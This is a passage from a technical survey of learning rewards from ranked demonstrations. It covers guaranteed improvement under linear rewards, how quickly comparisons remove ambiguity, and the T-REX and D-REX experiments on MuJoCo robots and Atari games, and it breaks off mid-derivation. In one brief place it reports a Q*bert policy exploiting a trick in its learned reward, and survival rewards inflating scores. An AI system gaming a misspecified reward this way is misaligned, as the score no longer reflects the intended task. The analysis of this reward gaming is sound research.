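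Now suppose the robot's designer doesn't know the signs but has the operator's ranking. A typical expert run, with totals of (4, 4), ranks above runs with totals of (2, 3) and (3, 1), so the observed improvements are (2, 1) and (1, 3). If the operator later ranks a run with totals of (3, 6) below the expert's, that adds the observed improvement (1, −2).

| Policy | Gain over E | Guaranteed by (2, 1) and (1, 3)? | Guaranteed once (1, −2) is added? |
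|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | Yes: 1 × (2, 1) | Yes |
| B | (4, −2) | No | Yes: 1.2 × (2, 1) + 1.6 × (1, −2) |
| C | (3, 0) | No | Yes: 1.2 × (2, 1) + 0.6 × (1, −2) |

With the original two comparisons, only A is a guaranteed improvement. C is not, even though it delivers three more parcels than the expert with an equally smooth ride. The better run in each comparison had more of both features, so the ranking does not establish that parcels are good. Weights of (−1, 3) fit both comparisons, and under them C scores 3 less than the expert. A designer who also knew that both weights were positive could add (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the list, which would make C a guaranteed improvement too.

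The run with (3, 6) was smoother than the expert's but delivered one fewer parcel. Since the operator ranked it lower, an extra parcel must be worth more than two units of smoothness. B delivers four more parcels than the expert and is only two units less smooth, so it must be better. The signs of the reward weights alone could not guarantee this, because B is worse than the expert on one feature. When two runs each have some advantage, the learner learns about the trade-off from their ranking, and the trade-off is the part of the reward that people find hardest to write down.

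The multipliers λ can be arbitrarily large. A policy with feature expectations of (24, 14) would gain ten times (2, 1) over the expert, so it would be a guaranteed improvement even though it is far beyond anything in the demonstrations. This extrapolation depends on a linear reward, under which the twentieth parcel is worth as much as the fifth. However, if none of the compared runs differ in some feature, such as noise, a guaranteed improvement must have exactly as much of that feature as the expert.

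### Trade-offs that no ranking of runs can settle

When outcomes are uncertain, even a complete ranking of runs may not determine which of two policies is better. In the three-action example, suppose a new action leads to the best state or the worst state with equal probability. Its expected reward is higher than action c's only if the gap between the best state and c's state is larger than the gap between c's state and the worst state. The best state, c's state and the worst state rank in the same order whether they are worth 1, 0.1 and 0 or 1, 0.9 and 0. The new action's expected reward is 0.5 in both cases, which beats c in the first and loses to it in the second.

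The limit that Skalse and colleagues described for demonstrations also applies to comparisons. If two reward functions produce the same preferences over runs, no amount of data comparing runs can distinguish them. Comparing policies can help, because someone who says whether they would take the gamble provides the missing inequality.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat comparisons of policies as a separate form of feedback, which they combine with comparisons of runs and with demonstrations from experts known to be within some distance of optimal. Each piece of feedback constrains the reward. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the smallest and largest difference in return between two chosen policies over all rewards that satisfy every constraint. If one of the policies is the expert's, this gives a numerical test for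 guaranteed improvement, which the other policy passes if its smallest gain over the expert is not negative.

In the paper's illustration, Alice assigns values the learner doesn't know to three kinds of object on a road. The learner must use six pieces of her feedback to estimate how much she prefers one policy to another. The true difference in return is 0.39, but the feedback is consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't tell which policy she prefers. Rob-ReL reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be wrong by twice as much.

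### How quickly comparisons reduce the ambiguity

Brown and colleagues present a much more optimistic calculation. They state that removing x% of the ambiguity takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random comparisons. By this formula, seven comparisons are enough to remove 99%, because each one halves what is left and 1/2⁷ is about 0.8%.

In the proof, each random comparison eliminates about half of the wrong rewards that remain on a finite list. This is correct for the first comparison. For later ones, the proof assumes that the wrong rewards are spread evenly over the comparisons, so that each is as easy to eliminate as any other. But a reward that is nearly right disagrees with the true reward about very few comparisons, while one that is nearly the opposite disagrees about almost all of them. Early comparisons therefore eliminate the rewards that are badly wrong, and those that remain are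 harder to eliminate.

With two features, we can calculate the effect exactly. Let θ be the angle between a wrong weight vector and the true one, measured from 0 to π. A comparison contradicts the wrong weights when its dividing line falls between the two vectors. If the direction of the comparison is uniformly random, this happens with probability θ/π. Wrong weights at angle θ therefore survive k independent comparisons with probability (1 − θ/π)ᵏ. Averaging over all angles, and substituting u = 1 − θ/π, gives the expected share of weights that survive:

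(1/π) ∫₀^π (1 − θ/π)ᵏ dθ = ∫₀¹ uᵏ du = 1/(k + 1)

Seven comparisons leave 12.5% of the candidate weights, and reaching 1% takes 99. The last stage is slow because only one comparison in 20 rules out weights that are 9 degrees from the true ones.

The halving rule becomes more accurate as the number of features grows, because most random weight vectors are then nearly at right angles to the true one and have about an even chance of agreeing with each comparison. With three features, the same calculation shows that 6.3% of the vectors remain after seven comparisons, and it takes 21 comparisons to reach 1%. With 100 features, less than 1% remain after seven.

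But the share of weights that survives is a poor guide to whether the learner can improve on the expert. Non-negative combinations of seven observed improvements span at most seven of the 100 dimensions. Almost any policy the learner might try will have a gain outside those dimensions, so it will not be a guaranteed improvement even though the ranking has ruled out more than 99% of the weights. In the delivery robot example, three comparisons leave 12.5% of the directions but are enough to guarantee A, B and C.

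Comparisons between real demonstrations are not random either, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward isn't feasible in practice. If the demonstrators all improve in similar ways, each new comparison mostly repeats the earlier ones. But someone who could choose which runs to compare could do much better than chance. With two features, if each comparison were chosen to split the remaining weights in half, the formula would be exact and seven comparisons would be enough.

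### Experts sorted into ranks

When several people do the same task, ranking the people may be easier than ranking their runs. Castro and colleagues sort demonstrators into a few ranks and compute each one's feature expectations. They then look for the weights that separate neighbouring ranks by the widest total margin. The method allows some demonstrators to be misplaced but penalizes these errors. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, it does not have to solve a new reinforcement learning problem at every step.

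They tested it in a room of 16 by 16 cells where even rows were more rewarding than odd ones, although the optimal policy did not reveal this. The learner saw that policy and three worse kinds of policy, chosen to differ in how they used the odd and even rows. Relative to the optimum, it consistently performed at least 20% better than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The test shows that ranked failures can improve a learned reward, but it could not show that a learner can outperform its best demonstrator, because one demonstrator was already optimal.

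Castro and colleagues also applied the method to taxis in Hangzhou. From a year of location records for 5,000 drivers, they selected ten drivers for each of three ranks, based on the share of the day they spent without a passenger. The learned reward was high at the airport, even though the best drivers did not go there especially often, and low on mountain roads where few people wait for taxis. The researchers found these results plausible but did not test whether a driver who followed the learned reward would find passengers sooner.

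Thirty drivers are also very few for this problem. The road network needed 4,406 weights, so the researchers split the city into areas with at most 130 features each. Differences between 30 drivers can span no more than 29 dimensions, so in the largest areas most of the reward depended on the rule of choosing the widest margin rather than on the ranking. Castro wrote the paper in 2011, and a conference rejected it that year. He posted it eight years later, after Daniel Brown, first author of the paper that adapted the three-action example, asked how to cite it. He wrote in a preface that he would not submit it for review in its current form.

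### Experts who are known to be nearly optimal

The learner might also know a limit on how bad an expert is. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner observes one optimal expert and several others, and knows that expert i's expected return from any state is at most ξᵢ below the optimal expert's. In the paper's simplest example, the optimal expert takes one action and a weaker expert takes another, with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's choice shows that r₁ ≥ r₂, and the limit on the weaker expert's loss adds that r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. Of the reward pairs that satisfy the first condition, 75% also satisfy the second when ξ = 0.5, and 19% do when ξ = 0.1.

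The weaker expert is informative only where it takes actions that the optimal expert avoids, and only if there is a tight limit on how far its return falls below the optimal expert's. Suppose the weaker expert is optimal for the same reward but discounts the future more heavily. Poiani and colleagues derive a limit of 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) from the two discount factors. With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.8, the limit is 10, which is also the largest possible return, so it rules out no reward functions.

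Poiani and colleagues proved that estimating the whole set of possible rewards never requires less data with the extra experts than with the optimal one alone. It can require much more if a weaker expert takes some actions only rarely, because the learner needs many samples to estimate how often.

These limits on an expert's loss require the difference in return between two policies to be small, whereas a strict ranking requires it to be above zero. The all-zero reward satisfies every such limit because it makes every difference zero, so limits alone can never guarantee a strict improvement.

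### Combining experts when none is optimal

In 2026, Kim and colleagues studied this setting without an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on its loss, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within its limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and shrinks it exactly when the new demonstrator's loss would exceed its declared limit under some reward in the set. If the declared limits are correct, the true reward stays in the set.

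Kim and colleagues proved two bounds on how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any surviving reward. One is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and has a small declared limit. The other can be small even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but it requires every badly wrong reward to violate at least one demonstrator's limit.

They tested the second idea on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and otherwise walked normally. Under the learned reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 on average with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a version of maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method fitted a reward to the combined behaviour of demonstrators who mostly ignored the shortcuts. In a similar test with a language model, five demonstrators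 each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score was higher for the optimal answer than for a slightly worse one in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five.

The shortfall in the grid test measures how well the optimal policy does under the learned reward. It doesn't directly measure success, which depends on how well a policy trained on the learned reward does under the true one. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere gives a shortfall of zero but gives the learner nothing to learn from. Kim and colleagues address this by choosing, among the surviving rewards, the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline policy. They also show that comparisons help if they include margins. If one demonstrator beats another by at least 0.1, and that one beats a third by at least 0.2, any reward that fits must separate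 the best and worst policies by at least 0.3.

Kim and colleagues argue that methods based only on rankings can fail where theirs succeeds. In their counterexample, one demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two mediocre ones nearly always take the second, and a poor one takes the third. The ranking places each of the other three above the poor demonstrator. A method that chooses the reward that makes these preferences most probable gives all the reward to the second action, because two of the three comparisons favour it.

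But this ranking never compares the best demonstrator with the mediocre ones, so it doesn't show whether the best action is better than the second. Kim and colleagues' method avoids the mistake because it is given a declared limit of zero for the best demonstrator, which identifies that demonstrator as optimal. If the ranking also placed the best demonstrator above the two mediocre ones, the ranking method would give all the reward to the best action.

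## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

The ranking method in Kim and colleagues' counterexample is Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019. Most earlier methods that learned from comparisons needed a person to supply the features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to play Atari games from comparisons, but their method needed thousands of judgements while the policy was training. T-REX learns features from raw observations, such as screen images, and needs only a ranking made beforehand.

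T-REX lacks the guarantee that a linear reward makes possible. Its network has tens of thousands of adjustable weights, so many different rewards fit any ranking of a few demonstrations. The one it learns may misjudge behaviour that is better than the demonstrations, so the case for T-REX rests on experiments.

### Explaining a ranking

IRL usually searches for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which Brown and colleagues call justifying the demonstrations. T-REX instead searches for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Even the best demonstration may score poorly under such a reward.

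In the delivery robot example, weights of (−1, 1) are consistent with the expert's behaviour but not with the operator's ranking, which puts the run with totals of (4, 4) above the runs with totals of (2, 3) and (3, 1). Under these weights, the three runs score 0, 1 and −2, so the second scores higher than the first. Weights of (0.6, 0.4) give scores of 4.0, 2.4 and 2.2, which match the ranking, and they also give policy A a higher score than the expert.

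### The pairwise loss

T-REX uses only the states in each demonstration, not the actions, so a video is enough. A neural network r̂ gives each state a reward, and the score of a run τ is the sum of the rewards along it:

Ĵ(τ) = Σ r̂(s), over the states s in τ

If run j ranks above run i, the probability that the network assigns to that order is

P = exp(Ĵ(τⱼ)) / (exp(Ĵ(τᵢ)) + exp(Ĵ(τⱼ)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. The loss for the pair is −ln P, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all pairs.

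Suppose the network initially gives the better run a score of 1 and the worse run a score of 2. Then P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the rewards for states typical of the better run and lowers them for states typical of the worse one. Once the scores are 3 and 1, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. At 6 and 1, the loss is below 0.01, so the pair has almost no further influence on training.

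For a linear reward without discounting, P is above 1/2 exactly when the weights satisfy the comparison's half-space constraint. But the loss does not strictly enforce this constraint, so if one comparison is mistaken and many others contradict it, training can leave a high loss on that pair.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it leaves part of the reward undetermined. Adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change the loss when the two runs are equally long. Once every pair is ranked correctly, doubling all the rewards reduces the loss further, so the size of the learned reward doesn't indicate the size of the true one.

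### Comparing short excerpts

Nine demonstrations give only 36 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. T-REX therefore compares short excerpts. It picks two demonstrations, cuts an excerpt of the same length from each, and labels the excerpt from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Two demonstrations of 1,000 steps give about 900,000 pairs of 50-step excerpts.

Some of these labels are wrong, because a good run can include a bad stretch. In the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues reduced the problem by starting the excerpt from the better run no earlier in the game than the excerpt from the worse run. This avoids comparing the end of a worse run with the start of a better one. It also biases the network toward giving higher rewards to later stages of the game, an assumption about the task that does not come from the ranking.

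For the simulated robots, they trained five networks on different random pairs of excerpts, divided each network's output by its standard deviation, and averaged the results. The averaging was meant to prevent overfitting. For Atari, they used one network and passed its output through a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so every step of a game earns a positive reward, which favours long games.

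The last step is to train a policy on the learned reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Learning the reward doesn't require running the environment, and the method solves only one reinforcement learning problem, whereas MWAL solves a new one in every round.

### Simulated robots

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three simulated robots in MuJoCo: a two-legged half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. Each robot had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To get demonstrations of varying quality, they used PPO to train a policy on the true reward, saved it 100 times during training and recorded one run of each saved version. They ranked the runs by true return and gave T-REX only the worst ones. Later stages of the experiment included more of the better runs.

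The table gives the distance travelled. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) infers the demonstrator's actions from the sequence of states and then copies them. The last column shows results for PPO trained on the true reward.

| Robot and stage | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah 1 | 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 7.71 | 7.39 | 199.11 |
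| Half-cheetah 2 | 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 23.59 | 8.42 | 199.11 |
| Half-cheetah 3 | 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 57.13 | 26.28 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 3.52 | 8.09 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 4.41 | 10.99 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 3 | 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 4.58 | 12.63 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 26.56 | 5.84 | 182.23 |

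T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. The half-cheetah results are the most convincing, because neither imitation method came close to the best demonstration. In the first stage the demonstrator could only crawl, and T-REX learned to crawl in a similar way but almost four times as far. On the hopper, GAIL also beat the best demonstration at every stage, and it beat T-REX in the second stage, so the ranking does not explain all of the improvement there.

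T-REX can outperform the best demonstration and still perform poorly, as the ant results show. In the first stage, it travelled three times as far as the best demonstration but less than 3% as far as a program trained on the true reward. In the second stage, the demonstrations were much better, and T-REX travelled only 13% as far as the best one. Brown and colleagues note that the learned reward tracked the true reward less closely on the ant than on the other robots.

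Besides the ranking, T-REX used part of the true reward. It trained its policies on the learned reward plus the simulator's standard penalty for using too much force. The researchers checked that this penalty alone did not teach a robot to move forward.

### Atari games

The second set of tests used eight Atari games. For each game, the demonstrations were 12 complete playthroughs by partly trained PPO programs. The reward network took four consecutive screen images as input. Brown and colleagues blanked out the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't simply learn to read them.

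The table shows average scores over 30 games for the best of three training runs. The last two columns come from a repeat of the test in which paid crowd workers ranked the demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Pairs the crowd ranked correctly | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686.0 | 3,335.7 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
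| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221.3 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 39.8 | 586.8 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742.0 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2.0 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 627.0 | 32,345.8 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373.3 | 747.3 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 332.9 | 1,032.5 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. BCO scored below the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL scored below it in every game except Space Invaders. T-REX still lost at Pong by an average of two points, while the best demonstration lost by six. It scored zero in Hero, although its demonstrations averaged 6,742.

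In some games, the network had clearly learned something about the goal. For Space Invaders, Brown and colleagues searched a set of recorded games for the screen with the highest learned reward. It showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared the aliens. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the screen with the highest learned reward had many bricks missing, and the screen with the lowest had none missing. But the learned reward tracked the true score poorly in Hero, Pong and Q\*bert, and in Q\*bert the policy got its high score from a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained.

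Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX with a method by Ibarz and colleagues that used both demonstrations and 3,400 comparisons made during training. That method beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but its demonstrations scored on average 38 times as high as T-REX's, so they were much harder to beat. In the seven games with results for both methods, Ibarz and colleagues' method scored higher in four and T-REX in three.

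### Human players and human judges

Two smaller tests brought in people. In the first, the demonstrations were 12 games by novice human players for each of five Atari games, still ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human game in three:

- Q\*bert, with 6,869 against 875
- Space Invaders, with 1,092 against 470
- Video Pinball, with 20,000 against 4,210

In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 551, below the human average of 818, and in Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero, where the best player had scored 2,600. Brown and colleagues point out that both games, like Hero, require navigating a maze while pursuing several objectives at once.

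In the second test, crowd workers watched pairs of the computer-generated games and chose the better one. Brown and colleagues collected six votes per pair, took the most common answer, and dropped ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. That left 54 to 59 comparisons for each game. They report that the rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, although their figure for Enduro is 58.6%, not much better than guessing. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but no longer did so in Pong and Enduro.

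In a separate experiment on the first-stage hopper, the researchers deliberately introduced errors by swapping neighbouring runs in the ranking. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs (about five of the 36) were wrong. Its results were also comparable on most stages when the researchers ranked runs by how far into training the program had made them, instead of by return.

The 15% figure applies to one robot and does not predict the crowd results. In Beam Rider, 37% of the crowd's comparisons were wrong, yet T-REX scored slightly higher than it had with the true ranking. In Q\*bert, 24% were wrong, and it scored twice as high as with the true ranking. The errors are unlikely to have helped. Scores probably vary too much between training runs for a few runs per game to show the effect of ranking errors.

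### Limits of the original tests

The demonstrations suited T-REX unusually well because most came from a program that was improving by training on the true reward. The differences between its earlier and later runs therefore tended to be changes that would raise the true reward further if taken further. A person who has stopped improving may produce good and bad runs that differ mainly by luck, and ranking those runs would be much less useful for learning how to play better. Brown and colleagues also used only the early or worst runs, so it was already clear that PPO could do much better on these tasks with the right reward.

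Except in the crowd test and the test that used the order of training, every ranking came from the true score. T-REX learned from the order of the scores without access to the scores themselves. In real use, nobody has a true score for ranking the demonstrations.

Choosing the best of three training runs also requires the true score. If the results of separate runs follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This boost may not matter much in Breakout, where T-REX scored seven times as much as the best demonstration, but it could matter in Seaquest, where the margin was 25%. The robot results don't have this problem because they are averages over five training runs. The true score influenced the method in Enduro as well. When short excerpts produced a policy that scored no points, the researchers switched to comparing whole games with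 most of the frames removed.

### Tests by other researchers

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* tested two versions of T-REX. The figures given earlier came from the version that used hand-made cost features, while the original version learns its own. Averaged over three training runs, the original version beat the average demonstration on pole balancing (199 against 116), the hopper (1,335 against 858) and the half-cheetah (1,017 against 686). It did far worse on the walker (20 against 891) and on the lunar lander, whether the demonstrations were computer-generated (−171 against 113) or human (−569 against 173). It beat the best demonstration only on pole balancing.

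These demonstrations set a higher standard than Brown and colleagues' did. The best hopper run, for instance, had a return four times the average. Shah and colleagues were also proposing a rival method and did little to tune any of the methods they compared. The results still show that success on one set of demonstrations may not carry over to another, even for the same robot.

Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, ran a larger test with skilled human players. They used recordings from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), which recorded four people playing 20 Atari games in a mode that let them pause at every frame to think. They ranked the recordings by true score and ran T-REX's default code on them. Even with all 300 minutes of play for each game, T-REX scored zero in six games. It scored below the human players' average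 in all 20 games, and below behavioural cloning in 12.

Better demonstrations did not lead to better policies. The table compares T-REX's scores in three games that both groups tested.

| Game | Average demonstration, partly trained program | T-REX | Average demonstration, skilled players | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 14.5 | 221.3 | 439.7 | 53.3 |
| Seaquest | 373.3 | 747.3 | 52,774 | 0 |
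| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 1,032.5 | 3,527 | 410.5 |

The two tests differ in other ways, so the quality of the demonstrations may not be the only cause. It could plausibly matter, though, because a policy starts training as a very bad player and needs a reward that distinguishes bad play from slightly less bad play. Games by skilled players contain few examples of either. A policy that ends up better than the demonstrations must therefore first improve from well below their level, in states the network may never have been trained to score. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes a related criticism, that T-REX trains its policy on a fixed reward even when the policy reaches states absent from the demonstrations. The paper's own method keeps updating its scoring model with data gathered during reinforcement learning.

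Saran and Short tried to improve T-REX by recording where the players looked. They added a loss term that penalised the reward network for ignoring those parts of the screen. With 300 minutes of play, this raised the Breakout score from 53 to 438, almost the human average, and the Demon Attack score from 463 to 17,589, well above the players' best 15-minute score of 10,460. Gaze gave the network information about what matters in the game that it had not found from the ranking alone.

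*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) describes Bayesian REX, a follow-up to T-REX that replaces its single reward with a large sample of rewards that fit the ranking. It beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested and outscored T-REX in three. *SPLASH!* (2025) notes, however, that T-REX struggles with long games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Hero.

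### Recent uses

Researchers have since applied T-REX or its pairwise loss outside games and simulated robots. *Communication Load Balancing via Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses T-REX to learn a reward for distributing traffic in communication networks. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) applies the loss to patients' records, ranking stable patients above those who went into shock.

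*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) combined T-REX with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without new trials. T-REX learned a reward from some ranked runs, and that reward was then used to label every state in the dataset. On one set of mediocre hopper runs, the resulting policy scored 80, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Behavioural cloning scored 30, and the same training method with the true reward scored 59. Ranking 5% of the runs was often enough, which meant ten runs for one hopper dataset.

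Policies trained on T-REX's learned reward outscored those trained on the true reward on most of the 13 datasets, though often by very little. Sestini and colleagues found that the learned reward made it easier for the offline method to estimate future returns, and that rescaling the true reward also improved the policy on one dataset. The higher scores therefore do not mean that the learned reward captured the task better. The reward mattered little on some datasets. On one set of expert hopper runs, a policy trained with a constant reward scored 95, because the training method also penalises departures from the recorded actions. In a three-dimensional city game, T-REX scored 34.5 and behavioural cloning 33.8. The rankings again came from true returns, and the researchers left rankings by people to future work.

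In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) at IBM used T-REX to improve a language-model agent that finds faults in computer systems. They collected 819 diagnoses by agents running on several language models. Another language model scored each diagnosis by comparing it with the known cause, and the researchers ranked the diagnoses by score. They used T-REX to learn a reward for each step from the ranking, then used offline reinforcement learning to turn the reward into advice about which component to inspect next.

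In six test scenarios, an agent with this advice found the cause more reliably than the same agent without it. Advice from a policy trained on the T-REX reward also ranked above advice from a cloned policy or from one trained only on whether the final diagnosis was right. However, the test did not compare the aided agent with the best of the recorded diagnoses, so it does not show that the learner outperformed its best demonstrator. The judge also needed the correct answers to produce the ranking.

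## Rankings produced without a judge

T-REX needs ranked demonstrations, but a real user has no true score to rank them by. A person can rank them by judgment, but this is slow and hard to do well when the demonstrations are about equally good. Several methods instead rank runs by a fixed rule, so nobody has to compare them. The accuracy of the ranking then depends on how well the assumption behind the rule holds.

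| What ranks higher | Assumption that replaces the judge |
|---|---|
| The run with less random noise | Random actions make the expert's behaviour worse |
| The run recorded later in training | The demonstrator improves with practice |
| The later frame of a successful video | The task keeps moving closer to completion |
| The expert's run, over the learner's | The expert is better than the learner |

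A learner that can observe the environment's reward, like the one in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, does not need a rule for ranking runs, because it can use the reward to score each one.

### Adding noise to a copy of the expert

In their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, Brown and colleagues introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which generates its own bad runs. It has five steps:

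1. Clone the expert's policy from unranked demonstrations.
2. Choose several noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each step, the clone takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
3. Record several runs at each noise level.
4. Rank every run above all runs with more noise, and treat runs with the same noise as equals.
5. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, then train a policy on that reward with PPO.

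Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels with five runs at each for simulated robots, and five levels with 20 runs at each for Atari games. With either setup, D-REX can produce 100 ranked runs from as little as one demonstration. Unlike T-REX, it needs the expert's actions and has to run the clone in the environment before it can learn a reward.

Adding noise to a simulated half-cheetah's actions, for example, usually slows the robot down. A reward that fits the ranking can therefore increase with speed, even beyond the speeds the expert reached. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, the network can't learn from the ranking whether to reward or penalise it.

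The argument for the ranking starts from the number of mistakes in a run. Suppose each state has one best action out of n, and the clone chooses it with probability β. With noise ε, the probability of a mistake at each step is

(1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n

The first term covers the clone's own mistakes and the second covers the random ones. When n is large, this is about 1 − β(1 − ε). With β = 0.6, a run of 1,000 steps contains about 400 mistakes without noise, 700 with ε = 0.5, and 1,000 when every action is random. In long runs, the actual number of mistakes stays close to the expected number, so the noisier run almost always contains more.

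By this formula, noise adds mistakes only if β is greater than 1/n, meaning the clone chooses the best action more often than chance. An expert who takes the wrong turn at a two-way junction 80% of the time fails this condition. Noise reduces the share of wrong turns from 80% towards 50%, so D-REX ranks the runs with the most wrong turns highest, and the learned reward may favour the wrong turn. An expert can be much better than chance overall and still have a few such habits. D-REX therefore has the same weakness as the noisily rational model of the expert, which also treats frequent actions as good.

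The argument also counts mistakes without weighing how much reward each one loses, and it assumes that the states in a run are independent. Brown and colleagues add an upper limit on the clone's loss that allows for mistakes leading to further mistakes. This limit rises with the noise, but that does not prove that the loss itself rises. They therefore tested directly whether performance falls as noise increases, using two robots and seven Atari games, and found that it fell almost steadily until it matched that of random actions.

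Even a correct noise ranking may provide little information about trade-offs. Suppose random driving gives the delivery robot feature expectations of (1, 2), and noise moves the expert's (4, 4) towards them in a straight line. Every observed improvement is then a positive multiple of (3, 2). If the reward is linear, the ranking guarantees an improvement only for policies whose gain over the expert is also a positive multiple of (3, 2), such as one with feature expectations of (7, 6). There is no such guarantee for policy A, whose gain is (2, 1), because weights of (−3, 5) fit every comparison and give A a lower score than the expert. Here, 100 ranked runs contain no more information than one comparison, but they would contain more if noise damaged some features sooner than others.

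### What D-REX achieved

The table shows average true returns. For D-REX, each figure is the best of three training runs. The last column shows a policy that received a reward of 1 for every step of the game. Brown and colleagues tested this policy only on Atari.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Reward for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
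| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| Half-cheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
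| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, by 77% on the hopper and 418% on the half-cheetah. The exception was Pong, where it lost by an average of 9.5 points, although the demonstrator usually won. In every other Atari game, its lowest score was higher than the demonstrator's lowest.

The half-cheetah result is good evidence for the method, since cloning and GAIL both did worse than the demonstration. The hopper result is much weaker evidence, because GAIL, which uses no rankings, scored higher than D-REX. D-REX's returns there also had a standard deviation of 1,574, so some of its runs scored far below the average.

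Brown and colleagues tested a reward for staying alive because the learned Atari reward is always positive, as in T-REX, which encourages long games. Rewarding survival alone beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert without using any demonstrations. D-REX scored higher still in all three, but much of its lead over the demonstrator may come from surviving longer. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because a player can make those games last indefinitely by doing nothing. Rewarding survival alone scored almost nothing in either, while D-REX beat the best demonstration by 85% in Enduro and 11% in Seaquest.

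The same problem could affect the hopper. Chen and colleagues, who developed a rival method, point out that the standard hopper task can end a run when the robot enters an "unhealthy" state. Because the hopper can't stand still or hop backwards, a constant reward would teach it to hop forward to keep the run going. They switched off the rule that ends unhealthy runs in their own tests.

D-REX still relied on some human judgement. In early Atari tests, the trained policy sometimes stayed at the start screen and collected a small reward at every step. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below everything else. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing might be the best choice in a very risky task.

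### Measuring how much the noise costs

D-REX records exactly how much noise went into each run, but the pairwise loss uses only the order. Chen and colleagues proved what this does in a simple case. Take three runs with increasing noise, whose total learned rewards are r₁, r₂ and r₃, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. The part of the loss that depends on r₂ is

ln(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + ln(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

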